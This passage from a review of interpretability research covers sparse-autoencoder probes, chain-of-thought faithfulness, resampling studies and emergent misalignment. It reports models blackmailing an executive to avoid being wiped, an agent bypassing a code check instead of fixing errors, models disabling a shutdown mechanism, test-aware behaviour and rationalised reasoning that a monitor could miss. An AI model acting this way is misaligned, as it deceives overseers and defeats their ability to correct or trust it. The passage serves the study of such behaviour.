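Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines the token's weight $a_t$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is an ordinary probe direction. Adding this baseline lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

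The DeepMind team ran a similar test at the same time. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether SAEs help detect when a user wants something harmful. They were most interested in unfamiliar prompts, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions. It also turned some harmful requests into harmless prompts that still looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The unfamiliar set used other datasets, two other jailbreaks and other ways of making requests harmless, such as asking for the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar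 ones. A jailbreak prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied.

A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Single latents could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

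Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation instead of the original, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Other possible reasons are that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE has latents for misleading patterns as well as for the real signal.

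The linear probe was already almost perfect on this task, so SAEs couldn't have done much better. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. Using an SAE latent for question marks, the team had found that only the harmless examples contained questions. If the team hadn't corrected this, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks.

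Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise basic SAE research and speculated that the field was over-invested in it. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. They planned to work next on how fine-tuning changes models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models.

### False novelties in crosscoders

Scholars in the stream soon found a problem with an SAE-based tool for one of these new subjects. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and its chat version. Each latent has one strength shared by both models, but a separate direction in each. When a latent's direction in the base model had almost no length, researchers had assumed that chat training introduced the concept it represents.

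In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many of these concepts also exist in the base model. As with shrinkage and absorption, the training objective caused the error. The usual sparsity penalty grows with the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, so training can shrink the base-model direction to zero when the concept matters only a little there. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept in the base model through other latents. Minder and colleagues developed a way to measure how much a latent contributes in each model. They also replaced the penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which greatly reduced the problem on Gemma 2 2B.

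### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and now chose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. For each project, it recommends naming a "North Star", the real goal, and a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that tracks that goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and to develop complicated ones only if those fail. It also recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

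The leading example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for simple methods.

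The Google DeepMind team also criticized its own SAE work, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a smaller error would let people do. The team had learned far more from practical tasks.

The MATS scholars' work was one of several factors in this change. The clearest evidence is from March 2025, when Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own" and cited the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, along with negative results on unlearning and steering, as further reasons. The scholars' study ran in parallel with DeepMind's test and did not prompt it. The two studies were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

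The link to the December agenda is looser. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists Engels among its eight authors and uses three MATS projects as worked examples. Two were about reasoning and fine-tuning, and the third was Ferrando and Obeso's work on whether models recognise names, which the team valued mostly as evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected things. The post doesn't say that any of the three caused the change. It credits rapid AI progress and people outside the team who had made similar arguments earlier. The crosscoder result fits the new emphasis on checking tools, but neither post gives it as a reason for the change.

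The team continued in this direction in 2026 with *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which János Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes to detect misuse of Google's main AI model. They found that existing probes generalised poorly from short to long inputs, so the near-perfect score on harmful requests did not show how well probes work in practice. Their findings informed probes that Google deployed.

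### Objections to the negative results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better.

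A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a useful tool ought to capture harmful intent. SAEs that did slightly worse than probes would have been fine, but the large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. This is a good argument against relying on SAEs to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent the model, whose own concept of harm may differ from the dataset's. Another commenter suggested that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

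The team agreed that one task can't show how useful a tool is. It based its case on the whole pattern of failed applications, known flaws and few convincing successes. It argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

The strongest remaining case for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label. The DeepMind team accepts this, but SAEs still have to compete with other ways of generating ideas. For example, in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

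Marks thinks results like this count against interpretability as a whole. If a method that involves no understanding of the model solves the task, the task needed interpretability less than people thought. He puts most linear probes in this category, because people use them as classifiers and never interpret the direction. One DeepMind researcher largely agreed, but thought that methods that use only a model's outputs might stop being enough in future. Marks sees more promise for interpretability in cases where no data can isolate the thinking researchers want to check. For instance, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe, and these are usually the same. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

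Critics of the December agenda worry about what it will discourage. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that competition with cheaper methods selects for work that improves a metric, whether or not it leads to understanding. Google DeepMind replies that a task can measure understanding, as when researchers must uncover a hidden goal or predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. A commenter on the post also argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have planned how their discoveries would be used. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way, but thinks too many researchers already do. The SAE results can't settle how the field should divide its effort.

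### Anthropic and Goodfire in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that the team had moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is weak evidence that the MATS results persuaded Anthropic, because Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems, and DeepMind had used Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its leading example a year earlier.

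Lindsey is also more worried about relying on what models write. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the chain of thought may miss more. If this continues, reading the chain of thought, one of the simple methods that interpretability has to outperform, will become less effective.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that the ambitious goal is more realistic than people thought. They study neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, which many researchers had considered too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and can study networks directly, without first training an SAE. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues present evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Switching off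 the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant role, and short descriptions of them let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text.

If this holds up, some of the disappointment of 2025 was with SAEs rather than with understanding networks in general. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with secret designs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give Goodfire some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In research done through an Anthropic fellowship, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

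Neurons have not yet passed the test that SAEs failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, and that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no labels and generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

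## 2025 to 2026: studying written reasoning and behaviour learned in fine-tuning

In 2025, scholars in the stream began studying models that reason in writing and the effects of fine-tuning, two of the subjects DeepMind had chosen when it moved away from SAEs.

People can read a model's chain of thought to look for mistakes or bad intentions. This works best if the text is faithful, meaning it matches the process that produced the answer. Earlier studies had mostly found unfaithful reasoning by planting hints in the prompt or errors in the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) instead looked for it in responses to ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. All three mentors co-authored the paper, which first appeared in March 2025.

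### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When they swapped the two names, the same reasoning would have led to yes, but the model often wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the original question and 126 times out of 200 to the swapped one. Each argument looks plausible by itself, but the model didn't write in either that the order of the names made a difference.

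The full test had 4,834 pairs of opposite questions about things like locations, the release dates of films and the lengths of books. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Arcuschin and colleagues removed pairs that a reader could interpret in more than one way, then collected 10 responses to each question from each of 15 models. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

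1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Over all questions of that type, the model leans towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one where this leaning would produce the wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of the questions about which book is longer. In one pair of questions, it is right 9 times out of 10 on the question whose correct answer is yes, and 3 times out of 10 on the one whose correct answer is no. This pair counts as unfaithful. If the scores were swapped, it would not, because a bias towards yes can't explain why the model wrongly answers no.

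GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Rates were much lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. A much larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly, because the model then made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

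The lowest rates are also hard to distinguish from noise. Arcuschin and colleagues' filtering reduced the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%, but they estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous. That is more than the share of pairs that R1 or Claude answered unfaithfully. However, when they collected more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

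They interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer and then writes an argument for it. The wording may instead change which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons correctly from them. This could explain why a model gives the same film two release dates.

The evidence only partly rules out differences in recall as the explanation. In the typical model, about 18% of unfaithful pairs involved a switch of argument with no inconsistent facts, which differences in recall can't explain. But about 52% involved inconsistent facts alone. Arcuschin and colleagues think these also look motivated, since the model gets a fact right for one question and wrong for its reverse, but differences in recall could produce that too. Their probes provide better evidence, because they detected part of the bias in the model's activations before it had written any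 reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, independently found something similar in small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. On most tasks, linear probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning started with an AUC above 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes made up a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The probes did worse on logic puzzles, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88, and steering rarely flipped a reasoning model's answers. Models therefore sometimes settle on an answer early, but probably less often when they need the reasoning to find it.

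Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in mathematics. One competition problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, solved the case $n=1$, tried one example for $n=2$ that failed, and then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every larger $n$. The answer was right, but the model had not done this examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for catching unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

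### Resampling the reasoning

A chain of thought can affect what a model does even if it is an incomplete account of the model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured these effects by cutting the chain off at a chosen sentence, having the model continue from there many times, and comparing the outcomes.

They used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him. Their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which makes self-preservation look like the motive.

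Deleting such a sentence once is not a good test, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes $A$ with and without the sentence $S$:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid S\text{ absent throughout})\;\|\;p(A\mid S\text{ present})\,\big]$$

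$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. In four open reasoning models, self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. For scale, if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, a drop in the blackmail rate from 50% to 47% would score about 0.002. Sentences that stated a plan, such as an email threatening to expose the affair, mattered more.

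This is evidence that self-preservation wasn't the main cause of the blackmail. It isn't conclusive, because a motive could affect the model's activations without appearing in its writing. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding.

Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect when inserted into the model's chain of thought. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Experiments that insert text the model didn't write may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

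Macar and colleagues also studied hints that a model follows but never mentions. They told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, then copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common with a hint. In this "nudged reasoning", as they call it, the hint biases many small choices, so a monitor looking for one false statement could easily miss its influence.

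### Why did the model do that?

Two scholars from the Winter 2026 cohort used similar methods to investigate suspicious actions. Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming against the company or may just be confused, and the two cases need different responses. In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues practised such investigations on open models. They read the chain of thought for possible motives, then changed the situation to test those motives.

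In one case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's pitch to investors. The company's files showed that its largest client used the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, and in none when Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance with something mundane. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several possible reasons for the warning together reduced it to about 3%. The rate also varied by recipient, from 88% for a board to 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. Ethical concern was the largest single factor, but the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too.

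The resulting paper, *Model Incrimination*, covers six situations. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for programming errors to some software and save its work. Existing errors blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check instead of fixing them. According to the follow-up post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the model bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers asked what someone else should do, it never recommended leaving the errors. These results suggest that the model was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task.

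It is harder to tell whether the model knew that the user would object. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose to show less more often after cheating. This is weak evidence that it did not know, because it may have recognised the test or not understood how to hide anything.

The same post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. For instance, models solving maths problems had disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that a test scenario was contrived.

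These results are encouraging for simple methods, but nobody knows the true motive in any of these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between several kinds of evidence. They also get their first ideas from the chain of thought, so this work too would become harder if models wrote out less of their reasoning.

### From narrow bad advice to general misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

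In Summer 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and a further co-author made test models that are easier to study. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. These produced misaligned behaviour more often than insecure code did, and more coherent answers. The effect appeared across model families and sizes, even with very small changes to a model, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts. The smallest was a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a simple matrix to one of them:

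$$\Delta\mathbf{W}=\mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{a}^{\top},\qquad \Delta\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

For any input $\mathbf{x}$, the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction $\mathbf{b}$. If that is enough to make a model misbehave broadly, the model must already have most of what it needs to do so.

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda then looked for a direction that different misaligned models share. They averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) recount in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that ablating a direction found in one model also reduced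 misalignment in others.

Haseeb and Tahir then looked for shared components in Qwen2.5-3B, using the same three sets of advice. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to each model's misalignment direction were the same in all three models. When they restored the five heads' original outputs, the misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. They tested this on only nine prompts, but restoring random sets of heads had smaller effects or none.

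The direction is less general than it first seemed. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. In the model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the medical direction reduced the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Format seems to be part of the reason, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. The three original datasets all use a question-and-advice format, so they were a weak test of whether the direction is universal.

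*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to learn because it is more efficient and more stable. A more efficient solution fits the training data well with a smaller change to the model, and a more stable one holds up better under small disturbances. This makes intuitive sense, since a narrow solution has to include both the bad behaviour and a rule for when to use it. If every training example is about medicine, ordinary training never rewards the model for learning that rule.

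Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution by varying the learning rate in different ways while training on risky financial advice. No run behaved meaningfully better in general while fitting the training data equally well. This fits the explanation, though other training methods might find such a solution.

The question is still open. Li and colleagues could predict which questions would get bad answers from how close the questions' activations in the original model were to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This suggests that the bad behaviour spreads unevenly from the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also warns that the effect can depend on trivial details. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

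### Training without a concept

Helena Casademunt and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether blocking a particular direction during training could prevent a model from getting worse through it. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), they identified directions for unwanted concepts and ablated them throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the task without them. This reduced misaligned responses about tenfold without changing the training data or hurting performance on the training task.

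*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a direction for a misaligned persona. Ablating it while training a small adapter reduced general misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. Ablating a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. When researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a larger model, ablation reduced the rate only from 21.4% to 9.8%. In another run, pushing activations away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing their component along it, raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. Ablation requires someone to identify the harmful concept in advance.

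### Readable traces of fine-tuning

Researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models to test whether interpretability methods can uncover hidden behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many of these tests may be too easy. They ran a model on 10,000 random texts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

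$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j=\text{average of }\big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j-\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the model's middle layer. The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues steered that model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

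They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had also shown that interpretability methods can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state openly.

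But the traces may be so clear because the test models are unrealistic. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can do better by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. In line with this, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved them on ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces. A method that works on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on a commercial one.

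Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible to the fine-tuning data when making test models. With equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning data, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. One of the three models they tried this on also learned the intended false facts less well, so a more realistic test model may show less of the behaviour researchers want to study. Concept ablation did little to remove the traces.
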